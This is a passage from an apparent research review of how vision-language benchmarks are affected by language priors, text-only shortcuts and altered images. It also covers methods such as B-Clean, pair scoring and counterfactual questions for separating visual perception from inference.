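Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were getting the usual number from recognizing the object in the picture rather than from reading its name. A language prior based only on the question's wording can't explain this. VQAv2's paired photographs would reveal it only if one of the pair showed an altered object, and COCO photographs hardly ever do.

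Other experiments support the view that models detect more than their answers show. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) sampled eight answers per question from each of three models on images that contradict common sense. At least one of the eight was right 15 to 22 percentage points more often than a single answer was. Eight attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly, so this is weaker evidence than the classifier that counted legs from the encoders' output.

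Training can improve a model's answers on one kind of altered image without reliably improving them on others. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small Qwen models counted legs almost perfectly when nothing about the picture suggested a usual number, but scored 0% on Vo and colleagues' images of altered animals. Training on simple drawings of birds and normally four-legged animals, with the number of legs varied, raised this to between 22% and 35%. The gains were smaller and less consistent on altered logos, flags and other objects. A higher score on one such test may therefore only show that a developer trained the model on similar images.

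Showing the model the normal version for comparison doesn't solve the problem either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 received the original and altered images together and got only 26.7% of the counting cases right, though it scored 86.3% on industrial images.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

On the simplest WHOOPS! task, telling weird images from normal ones, the gap between models and people has shrunk from 42 points to 12. *Through the Looking Glass* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracies of 79.9% for GPT-4o, 50% for zero-shot BLIP-2 and 92% for people. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher, but there appear to be no published WHOOPS! results for them.

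However, a model may not need to understand what is wrong with an image to do this task, because weird images may have something in common that a classifier can detect. Rykov and colleagues also made a larger set of 824 weird and normal images, on which people scored 82.2% and GPT-4o scored 81.6%. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text and can't write explanations, also reached 81.6% after training on such images.

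Another result suggests that models often describe an anomaly without recognising it as one. LLaVA 1.6 with the language model Mistral 7B scored only 56.9% on WHOOPS! when asked directly whether each image was unusual. But when it wrote short factual statements about the images and a separate language model, Gemma2-9B, judged them, the score was 73.0%. Gemma never received the images, so LLaVA's statements must have contained enough information to reveal many of the anomalies.

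Newer benchmarks leave a much wider gap between models and people. In November 2026, Lin, Su and colleagues published 4,698 multiple-choice questions about synthetic images in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*. The images show things such as black bananas and burning ice cubes, and the questions cover objects, colours, numbers, positions and what is counter-intuitive. The best commercial model they tested got about 60% right, while people got 96.0%. Lin and colleagues excluded images in which the relevant object was small, so difficulty seeing small details is unlikely to explain the difference.

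*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on scenes that are rare but possible. This avoids impossible images, such as a burning ice cube, which a model might reasonably discount. In one scene, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114, and the model has to report what he wrote. Most models answered 114. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 68.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.9%, excluding questions that a model had answered correctly without the image.

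More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to think step by step lowered its score on these rare scenes from 51.3% to 43.1%. Alzahrani and colleagues found that turning on the thinking mode of four models raised their average score on altered images by 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some images had been digitally altered raised their average on those images by 4.3 points. Both gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between the models and people.

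Some of the remaining difficulty may come from generally weak vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 current models on questions that people find easy. The models averaged 83% on vision, their lowest category, and 98% on mathematics and algorithms. But weak vision can't be the main reason models fail on altered objects, because the same models do well on the unaltered versions.

The results of Alzahrani and colleagues also show that a model can score high on normal images and still do poorly on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of all 16 models on the normal images, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, did best on the altered images, with 64.6%. Someone choosing a model by its score on normal images would have picked one that got more than half of the altered ones wrong.

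## Removing or altering the image in newer benchmarks

Goyal and colleagues designed VQAv2 to make models use the picture, yet text-only models can still answer about 40% of its questions correctly. Researchers designed many later benchmarks for the same purpose. In two papers from 2026, researchers tested some of these by removing the images, and their main results seem to conflict. Models fell to near chance in one paper but kept most of their accuracy in the other.

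### Black pictures and replaced objects

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models, mainly on 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. Half the correct answers are "yes". They also used the yes/no questions of MME and the multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA. For the "no image" condition, they gave the models an all-black picture because some can't run without an image. In a milder condition, they blacked out all but the bottom-right quarter of the photograph. The table gives the range of scores across the seven models.

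| Benchmark | Original image | Three quarters black | All black | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 94–98% | 76–81% | 50–57% | 50% |
| MME | 79–92% | 66–81% | 50–56% | 50% |
| A-OKVQA | 77–90% | 64–72% | 38–51% | 25% |

Without the image, all the models drop to near chance on POPE and MME. Lan and colleagues make this claim without excepting A-OKVQA, where even the weakest model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 38%, compared with 25% for choosing at random among four options. Schwenk and colleagues had removed the A-OKVQA questions that a 2018 model could answer from the options, but current models contain far more knowledge.

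The 50% on POPE doesn't come from random guessing either. In a variant that also allowed the answer "unknown", six of the seven models answered "no" to nearly every question about a black picture, which scores 50% because half of the reference answers are "no". But "no" is the correct answer when a question asks whether a black picture contains a baseball glove. The models responded to the image and lost points only because the reference answers still described the original photograph.

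Lan and colleagues were surprised by how little some kinds of damage to the image input lowered scores. They randomly deleted some of the image tokens (the image encoder's output vectors) before the language model received them. With 75% of the tokens deleted, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% on POPE. Two other models showed no steady decline and scored slightly higher with a quarter of the tokens deleted than with none deleted.

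By that stage, however, the encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and also found that the vectors for different regions grow more alike in the encoder's deeper layers. The remaining quarter of the tokens may therefore still describe most of the scene. Blacking out three quarters of the photograph itself is a stricter test, and it lowered the models' POPE scores by 14 to 19 points.

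Lan and colleagues consider even that a small loss when so much of the image is covered, but a person answering only from the visible quarter might lose about as much. Covering the image doesn't change the right answer when the object was never there, and many objects extend into the visible quarter. In the variant with "unknown", LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported 61% of the objects that were in the original image and answered "no" for 95% of those that weren't. Nobody seems to have tested how well people do with the same quarter.

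Replacing the object is much better evidence. Lan and colleagues used an image-editing model to replace the object mentioned in the question with an unrelated one in 117 photographs, so that the correct answer was always "no", and checked the results by hand. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. With 117 photographs, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so LLaVA is clearly worse than the Qwen models, but the ranking among the Qwen models is unreliable.

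Nearly all of the same models say "no" when the picture is black, so the wording of the questions can't explain these answers. The "yes" must come from the rest of the scene. A baseball field makes a glove likely, much as a dog's body led the models that Vo and colleagues tested to report four legs.

Blacking out only the object's pixels had a weaker effect, and the models still said "yes" to 67% to 94% of the questions. But this leaves a black silhouette, and a person might also say "yes" to a glove-shaped one. When black covered the whole rectangle around the object, the models said "yes" to between 44% and 84% of the questions.

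Results also depend on the form of the question. Qwen3-VL-8B answers "no" to yes/no questions about black pictures, but when Lan and colleagues asked it to describe them, 95.5% of its descriptions included at least one object that wasn't there, compared with 32.8% for the original photographs. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the rate on black pictures was only 5.1%, so it varies a lot even within one family of models.

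### Answering with no image at all

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) left out the image without telling the models. They first asked 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist. The commercial models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described these pictures without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" as the number on a nonexistent Texas license plate. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

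They then ran four models without images on six benchmarks. Three are medical (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The others are MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions from 30 subjects, and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. For each model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

The models' averages were between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

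This ratio includes answers that are correct by chance. The version of VQA-RAD they used consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%. Qwen3-VL-32B has a mirage score of 52% on POPE by the same formula, because it answers "no" when shown black images. The two papers' headline figures are therefore closer together than they look.

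A fairer measure subtracts the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. The table does this for MMMU-Pro, using the published figures unchanged and assuming four options per question, as Asadi and colleagues describe.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
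| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

With text alone, these models still achieve a third to a little over half of their gain over guessing, which is a lot for a benchmark whose designers tried to remove questions that can be answered without the image.

Asadi and colleagues also write that in every case, accuracy without images exceeded the further gain from adding them, but their own counts don't fully support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions correctly without images, or 32%, and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

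They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, it scored higher than all the large commercial models and beat the average radiologist, who had the X-rays, by more than 10%. Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because the language model came out about nine months before the benchmark.

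The wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many of the answers to anyone who has studied enough of them, so the result doesn't mean that a text model can diagnose a patient. The radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result seriously undermines ReXVQA, but it is weaker evidence about how a general-purpose model answers questions it hasn't trained on.

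### Whether the model knows the image is missing

Text-only scores also depend on whether the model is told that the image is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 this and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they compared than when they left the image out without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, its score was lower in 23 subjects and higher in five when it was told.

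They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they say they haven't identified the mechanism. A more ordinary explanation is that the guessing prompt made GPT-5.1 more cautious, or that the prompt's extra instruction to write down a reason changed how the model answered. There is better evidence that models have learned something about the benchmarks themselves. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

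A model that answers confidently about a missing image may still be able to tell that something is missing. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, asked models questions about ordinary photographs, half of which couldn't be answered from the photograph. When the models were simply asked to answer, eight open models declined 11% of the unanswerable questions on average and three commercial models declined 16%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the open models flagged 78% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models flagged 95%.

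The direct question also led the models to reject 23% and 32% of the questions that did have an answer. Still, the models often seem to have the relevant information but not use it when asked a plain question. He and Chen's training method raised the share of correct decisions to answer or decline from 59% to 89% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also trains models to decline when the image is blank or wrong, and reports that the remaining failures occur mostly when a wrong image is hard to tell from a valid one.

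If training like this spreads, text-only scores will become harder to interpret, because a model that declines to answer without an image scores low even when the questions are easy to guess.

### Why the results differ, and what they mean for VQAv2

A question such as "Is there a dog in the image?" contains no clue to its answer, and POPE has equal numbers of each answer, so knowledge doesn't help. Exam questions contain far more information. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about a cartoon of the Grange, a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation. Asked which group supported the Grange most strongly, the text-only model Llama 3 70B correctly chose "Western farmers" without the cartoon. In another example, the task is to label the five stages of a virus infection in a figure, and Llama correctly picked the option that lists the stages in their usual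 order.

A-OKVQA falls between these extremes. Its multiple-choice questions require everyday knowledge, and scores without images are well above chance but below the highest such scores on the exam benchmarks. The studies also used different models. Lan and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, while Asadi and colleagues tested large commercial ones that reason at length before answering. Replacing the image with a black picture also differs from removing it, because a black picture shows that the object isn't there, while having no picture leaves the model free to assume one.

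Neither result transfers directly to VQAv2. VQAv2 has no options to compare, so random guessing would score close to zero, but text-only models still do fairly well because its answers are short and a few are very common. Its yes/no questions resemble POPE's but aren't balanced object by object. Few of its questions describe a medical case or a historical event in enough detail for specialist knowledge to replace the picture. OK-VQA is closer to the exam benchmarks, and GPT-3 got almost two thirds of its score there from the question alone.

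Of these findings, the object-swap results probably apply best to VQAv2, since its questions are also about what is in ordinary photographs. No one appears to have published that experiment on VQAv2.

### Does B-Clean leave a test of vision?

Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. B-Clean then deletes each question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the rest with images. An optional step also deletes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but Asadi and colleagues didn't use it in their tests.

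With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the models, B-Clean deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77% of MicroVQA. It is tempting to conclude that three quarters of these questions don't need the image. But the procedure deletes a question after a single lucky guess. On a four-option question a random guesser is wrong with probability 0.75, so three independent guessers would delete

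1 − 0.75³ = 58%

of the questions, even if every one of them required the image.

That figure depends on the number of options, which varies between versions of MMMU-Pro. According to Yue and colleagues, the official score averages a version with up to ten options and one in which the whole question appears in a screenshot or photo. The four-option version is only for comparison. Random choice scores 12.8% on the version with up to ten options, because not every question has all ten, so three random guessers would delete about 34% of the questions. Asadi and colleagues describe the MMMU-Pro they used as having four options, A to D, so the relevant figure should be 58%.

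One of their results suggests that they mixed up versions of MMMU-Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% on the whole benchmark and 68.2% on the 428 questions left after 1,302 were deleted, so with images it answered about 884 of the deleted questions correctly. Without images, it had answered 858 of them correctly. If it kept these answers when given the images, it got only 26 of the other 444 right, or 6%, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the 68.0% comes from the harder official version and the other figures from the four-option one. The mirage scores for MMMU-Pro would then be too high, because each would be an accuracy on the easier version divided by one on the harder version.

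How many deletions come from luck? The three models averaged 47% on MMMU-Pro without images. Suppose all of them can answer the same 30% of the questions from the text and guess at random on the rest. Each would score

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%,

and together they would delete

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.58 = 71%

of the benchmark. This is close to the 75% that B-Clean deleted, and more than half of these deletions would be due to luck.

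Real models don't guess independently, so the true share is probably smaller. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) found that when two models were both wrong on a question in the benchmark MMStar, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Models that tend to make the same guesses also guess correctly on the same questions, so together they delete fewer questions.

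B-Clean changes the kind of question left in a benchmark as well as the number, because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong when guessing from the text. If the image is hard to read, a model may fall back on the same wrong guess. Questions with incorrect reference answers also tend to survive, since a model is unlikely to guess the particular wrong answer marked as correct. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, or about 37 of 240 questions. Asadi and colleagues list five options for this benchmark, so random guessing would get about 48 right. The shortfall could be chance, but if the cleaned test measured only vision, a model that could see anything useful in the images should score well above this level.

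On POPE, if every model answers "no" without an image, B-Clean deletes all the questions whose answer is "no", and a model that always answers "yes" then scores 100% on the remaining questions.

Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, and take this as a sign that text had inflated the scores behind the original ranking. But the differences between the models are small. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same two models were only 0.4 points apart before the cleaning.

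The B-Clean paper acknowledges that the method gives only relative results for the models used in the cleaning. Each new model requires a new version of the benchmark, which shrinks as models are added. Ten models guessing at random would remove about 94% of the questions in a four-option test, because one correct guess is enough to remove a question.

### Filtering with several models and several tries

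Other researchers filter a benchmark once, before releasing it, and lucky guesses affect some of their rules much less. Yue and colleagues made MMMU-Pro from an older benchmark, MMMU. They had four text-only models answer each question ten times and required an answer even if a model replied that it needed the image. They removed a question if at least three of the models answered it correctly more than five times. Even if each model picked one option at random and repeated it all ten times, this rule would remove only about 5% of four-option questions by luck.

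The rule is still lenient, because it keeps questions that two of the models can reliably answer. Yue and colleagues therefore also increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed them twice. The table shows how GPT-4o's own score fell.

| Version | GPT-4o | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (validation set) | 69.1% | 22.1% |
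| MMMU-Pro, four options | 64.7% | 24.9% |
| MMMU-Pro, up to ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, question inside the image | 49.7% | 12.4% |

Removing the text-solvable questions lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.4 points, and adding answer options lowered it by another 10.7. If GPT-4o could answer some questions without guessing and guessed at random on the rest, the extra options should have lowered its score by about six points. The rest of the drop probably comes from new wrong options that are more tempting than the old ones.

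Putting the question inside the image makes the test harder without making the original picture any more necessary. A model that can read the screenshot has the same text as before and can use the same shortcuts. This version mainly adds a test of reading and of separating the question from everything around it.

MMStar uses a similar filter followed by manual review. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced it, arguing that many questions in earlier benchmarks don't need the image and that some have leaked into training data. MMStar's 1,500 questions come from six older benchmarks. One of these is ScienceQA, where a text-only model can solve more than half of the questions, according to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024).

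The audit by Degtiarev and colleagues suggests that the filter mostly worked. They ran three small models on MMStar with and without images. On 303 questions (20.2%), the models' combined accuracy was the same without the image as with it. But all three models were wrong both times on 164 of these questions, and all three were right without the image on only 26, so 20.2% is not the share of MMStar that can be answered without images.

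Degtiarev and colleagues also estimated how often such ties happen by accident. They shuffled the no-image results so that each question received another question's, then counted the ties again. Accidental ties made up 17.0% of the benchmark, which leaves an excess of 3.2 points. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), where knowledge can most easily replace the picture. B-Clean needs a similar correction. However, the audit is weakened by one of its models, GPT-5 nano, which gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions when asked without images.

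Filters also go out of date, because newer models may not need the image for questions that older models couldn't answer without it. Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro using text-only models from 2024, and Asadi and colleagues report that newer models answer 45% to 50% of it without images. The newer models may know more, or they may have seen the questions in training.

For MMGist, Yuan and colleagues tested a newer panel of five models from different companies on a pool of 18 benchmarks. Each model answered every question eight times without the image. The models' average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Yuan and colleagues removed questions with average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions, which eliminated 9,465 of the 23,250 questions (40.7%).

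Lucky guesses matter less here than in B-Clean. If each of the five models picked one option at random and kept giving it, about 10% of four-option questions would cross the threshold, whereas three models guessing at random would remove 58% under B-Clean's rule. Around 40% is therefore a more believable estimate of how much of these benchmarks current models can answer from text alone, though it still depends on which models are tested.

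After further filters removed questions that were too easy or faulty, only 15.7% of MMMU remained, compared with 96.0% of ZeroBench, a very hard visual benchmark. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is a point in favour of the older benchmarks, since scores that overstate models' visual ability can still show fairly well which of two very different models is stronger. They are less reliable for models that are close together, such as GPT-5, which dropped three places.

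### Training a text-only model on the test set

A text-only model that has never trained on a benchmark can reveal questions answerable from general knowledge, but it may miss patterns peculiar to that benchmark, which later models could learn from similar training data. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for these patterns by splitting a benchmark's test questions into five parts, training the text-only model Qwen2-7B on the questions and answers in four, and testing it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it.

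This is close to how Agrawal and colleagues found the patterns in the 2015 VQA dataset, but they had a separate training set, which most newer benchmarks lack. The table compares the text-only model before and after training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
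| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which test spatial understanding, have the largest gains. Both use questions written from templates, and their answers follow patterns similar to those in VQA. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting answers are "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, "books" is the answer in 60 of the 64 cases where it is an option.

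The text-only model learned almost nothing on MMMU, but that result alone doesn't show that MMMU tests vision well. GPT-4o, with no such training, answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image. GPT-4o's success seems to come from knowledge, while success on VSI-Bench can come from learning patterns in the test. Designers need to check both how well an existing model answers without the image and how much a text-only model gains from training, because a benchmark can pass one check and fail the other.

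Habits learned from a benchmark's style of question can be mistaken for better visual understanding. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the 20.4-point gain would probably conclude that the model had become much better at understanding rooms.

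They then used handwritten rules aimed at predictable answers to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions were removed. An automatic version raised the gap to only 14.1 to 14.7 points. On MMMU, pruning did no better than random removal.

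B-Clean has no such comparison with random removal, so we can't tell how much of the fall in scores came from its choice of questions. But Brown and colleagues' rules removed 86% of one type of question about direction and 2% of another, so the shorter VSI-Bench tests a different mixture of skills. They also didn't check it for new patterns. A small gain is only a lower limit, because a stronger text-only model might learn more.

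Text-only checks cannot find shortcuts that involve the picture, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. For the swapped objects in POPE, for example, the models answered "no" without a real image, which makes the questions seem to require vision. But many of the "yes" answers came from the rest of the scene. Detecting this shortcut requires a changed picture or a pair of similar pictures with different answers.

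## Tests that separate inference from perception and recall

A model that answers correctly after someone replaces the object in a photograph has used the picture, but it may not have reasoned. For example, "Is there a baseball glove in the image?" requires no inference once the model has detected the glove. To test inference, researchers must establish that the model detected the relevant things and knew the relevant facts, then check whether it drew the right conclusion. Each design they have tried controls for only part of this.

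### Adding an "if" to VQAv2 questions

*What If the TV Was Off?* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) takes photographs and questions from VQAv2 and adds a supposition to each question. One photograph shows two cats, one of them on a television screen. The original question asks how many cats are in the image, and the new one asks how many there would be if the TV was off, which changes the answer from two to one. Because the photograph stays the same, the original question works as a control for perception. A model that answers two to both questions has counted the cats correctly, so its error on the new question is not in counting.

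The dataset, C-VQA, has 3,144 of these questions. In 1,150 of them, the supposition adds or removes a stated number of objects, so the model has to count and then add or subtract. In another 864, the supposition changes the number indirectly, as with the television. The other 1,130 are yes/no questions, usually with a supposition that reverses the answer. The table gives accuracy on the plain question, then on the version with "if".

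| Model | Direct change in number | Indirect change in number | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL | 43.4 → 32.3 | 49.1 → 37.5 | 77.8 → 75.1 |
| InstructBLIP with FlanT5-XXL | 57.7 → 42.1 | 58.9 → 43.8 | 83.1 → 73.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62.0 → 41.0 | 66.4 → 41.2 | 88.0 → 60.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.1 → 30.7 | 69.2 → 29.4 | 88.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-4V (a tenth of the questions) | 50.4 → 14.6 | 56.8 → 40.7 | 65.9 → 48.0 |

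BLIP-2 keeps about three quarters of its counting score, while Qwen-VL-Chat loses more than half. A bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. InstructBLIP has the same language model as BLIP-2 and was trained on VQAv2, which probably helped it more on the plain questions than on the new ones. On yes/no questions, it scores 5.3 points higher than BLIP-2 without the "if" and 1.2 points lower with it.

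GPT-4V's 14.6% is oddly low, less than half of BLIP-2's score on questions that need only a count and a small sum. It seems unlikely that GPT-4V was worse at addition, so it may have lost credit for the form of its replies. Asking four of the other models to think step by step didn't help much. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained about a point on the counting questions, and Qwen-VL-Chat fell from 29.4% to 24.9% on the indirect ones.

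The yes/no results are the hardest to interpret. The correct answer is "no" for 55% of the new questions, so a program that always answers "no" would beat Qwen-VL-Chat. Some questions can be answered without the photograph. One is whether a cat would be asleep if it was woken up, and the answer is "no" whatever the cat in the picture is doing. A text-only baseline would show how common this is, but there doesn't seem to be one for C-VQA.

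In an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter control. They kept only questions that ViperGPT, a system that answers by writing and running short programs, had answered correctly before a supposition was added. Its remaining errors should then come from the supposition. ViperGPT scored 80.6% on direct changes but only 31.6% on indirect ones. When asked whether some vegetables would be cooked if they were raw, it wrote a program that ignored the "if" clause and answered "yes".

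This filter works only for the model that did the filtering, and other models' scores depend on details of the test. BLIP-2 scored 51.8% on the earlier version's yes/no questions, well below the 65.7% it would have scored by always answering "no". It scored 75.1% on the later version. Its score on the plain questions also rose, so the improvement more likely came from a change in the prompt or the questions than from a change in its reasoning.

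Zhang and colleagues also made 3,000 synthetic puzzles about flowers and dots. BLIP-2 scored 17.5% on the plain multiple-choice questions, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing. We can't use its 20.2% score on the versions with "if" to judge inference, because it couldn't answer even the plain questions.

GPT-4V is the newest model in the study, so these scores are a poor guide to what models do now. But models from late 2026 still make a related mistake. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 8% of the wrong answers came from questions with an altered detail, where the model solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise.

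The best evidence in C-VQA comes from the indirect counting questions, because the model has to work out which visible objects the supposition affects. If it gets both versions of a question right, it has probably connected the supposition to the scene. It could still have guessed correctly, since the answers are small numbers and 0, 1 and 2 are especially common.

### Requiring several right answers at once

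Scoring related questions together makes lucky guesses less likely to earn credit. *NaturalBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 7,600 English items in groups of four, with each group combining two similar photographs and two questions. Within a group, changing only the photograph or only the question changes the answer. All the questions have two options, mostly "yes" and "no".

A coin toss gets one answer right half the time, but it gets all four right only

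(1/2)⁴ = 6.25%

of the time. Always answering "yes" earns 50% on single answers and nothing on groups. As with VQAv2's pairs, a model that ignores the photographs always gets at least one answer wrong.

A model that can answer half of the groups and guesses the rest, with a 50% chance of getting each answer right, scores 75% when answers are scored singly. It scores 62.5% if it has to get a question right for both photographs, and 53.1% if it has to get all four answers in a group right. Guessing therefore adds 25 points when answers are scored singly, but only about three when all four have to be right.

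The last column of the next table is calculated from the published scores. When a model gives the same answer for both photographs, that answer is right for exactly one of them, so the share of such pairs is twice the difference between the first two columns.

| | Single answers | Right for both photographs | All four right | Same answer for both photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XXL | 61.0 | 25.8 | 7.7 | 70% |
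| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 | 34% |
| o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 | 25% |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 | 6% |

BLIP-2 scores 61% when its answers are counted individually, but only about chance level when they are scored in pairs, because it gives the same answer twice in seven pairs out of ten. The comparison is a little unfair to BLIP-2, since the researchers used it and CLIP to find many of the photograph pairs, keeping those that the two models matched with the wrong captions.

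o3's group score is almost exactly what we would expect if it got each answer right 86.1% of the time independently (0.861⁴ = 55%). It still repeats answers, but its errors don't cluster much within groups.

A model that gives the same answer for both photographs may still be able to tell them apart. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to each answer, and shifted the cutoff so that its answers for the two photographs had to differ. GPT-4o's score on pairs then rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Part of that rise is automatic, because guessing gets both answers right 50% of the time when they must differ. Even so, the models usually assigned an answer a higher probability for the photograph it matched, and a bias toward "yes" often hid this.

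Pair scoring is therefore a good way to test visual grounding, but it doesn't make perception questions test reasoning. Many NaturalBench questions are about attributes, positions and actions. Some require comparison, such as whether two people are looking in the same direction, and GPT-4o did worse on these. Goyal and colleagues scored an early model by pairs on VQAv2, and anyone with a newer model's individual answers could do the same. Scoring only the questions that need reasoning would test inference better.

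*DARE*, by Sterz and colleagues, keeps the photograph and question fixed and changes the multiple-choice options. A model gets credit only if it picks the right option from each of three different sets of four, which random guessing would achieve 1.6% of the time. Scores on this test were up to 33.6% lower than with one set. In one question about the location of some luggage, a wrong option is "In a luggage rack", which a model might pick without using the photograph. Passing shows that the answer doesn't depend on one lucky set of options, but a model could still pass by recalling the same fact three times.

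### Puzzles that need little knowledge

Neither pairing nor changing the options separates inference from recall. Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *VisualPuzzles* with 1,168 multiple-choice puzzles that need only everyday knowledge. Many come from the logic section of the Chinese civil service examination.

They checked the design by having GPT-4o list what someone would need to know to answer 50 of the puzzles and 50 questions from MMMU, the college-level benchmark. The lists averaged 1.1 items for the puzzles and 3.9 for MMMU. When tested on this knowledge, many models answered over 90% of the questions for the puzzles correctly, but most scored below 60% on those for MMMU. Missing knowledge therefore rarely explains a model's failure on one of these puzzles.

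The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 57.0% overall. The median person scored 75.0%, and a person at the 5th percentile scored 57.5%. The gap between the model and people varies a lot by type of puzzle.

| Type of puzzle | Median person | o4-mini | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.0 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| Algorithmic (following rules) | 88.0 | 65.3 | 22.7 |
| Inductive (finding a pattern) | 50.0 | 33.0 | 17.0 |
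| Deductive | 80.0 | 75.5 | 4.5 |
| Analogical | 66.0 | 68.7 | −2.7 |

Each of the 70 volunteers did only some of the puzzles, so the medians for individual puzzle types are rough. Still, o4-mini nearly matched people at drawing conclusions from stated premises and was far behind them at spatial puzzles. This fits a problem with vision better than a general inability to reason. But a vision problem doesn't fully explain the results, because o4-mini did well on the analogical puzzles, all of which have pictures as options.

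Song, Ou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion after examining 100 errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. They class 56% as reasoning errors, 21% as perceptual and 17% as spatial. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* attributes failures on another set of puzzles, which also need little knowledge, mostly to misperception. The two studies used different puzzles, but each also had to decide where perception ends and reasoning begins, and an error in judging how a shape is rotated could be classed as either.

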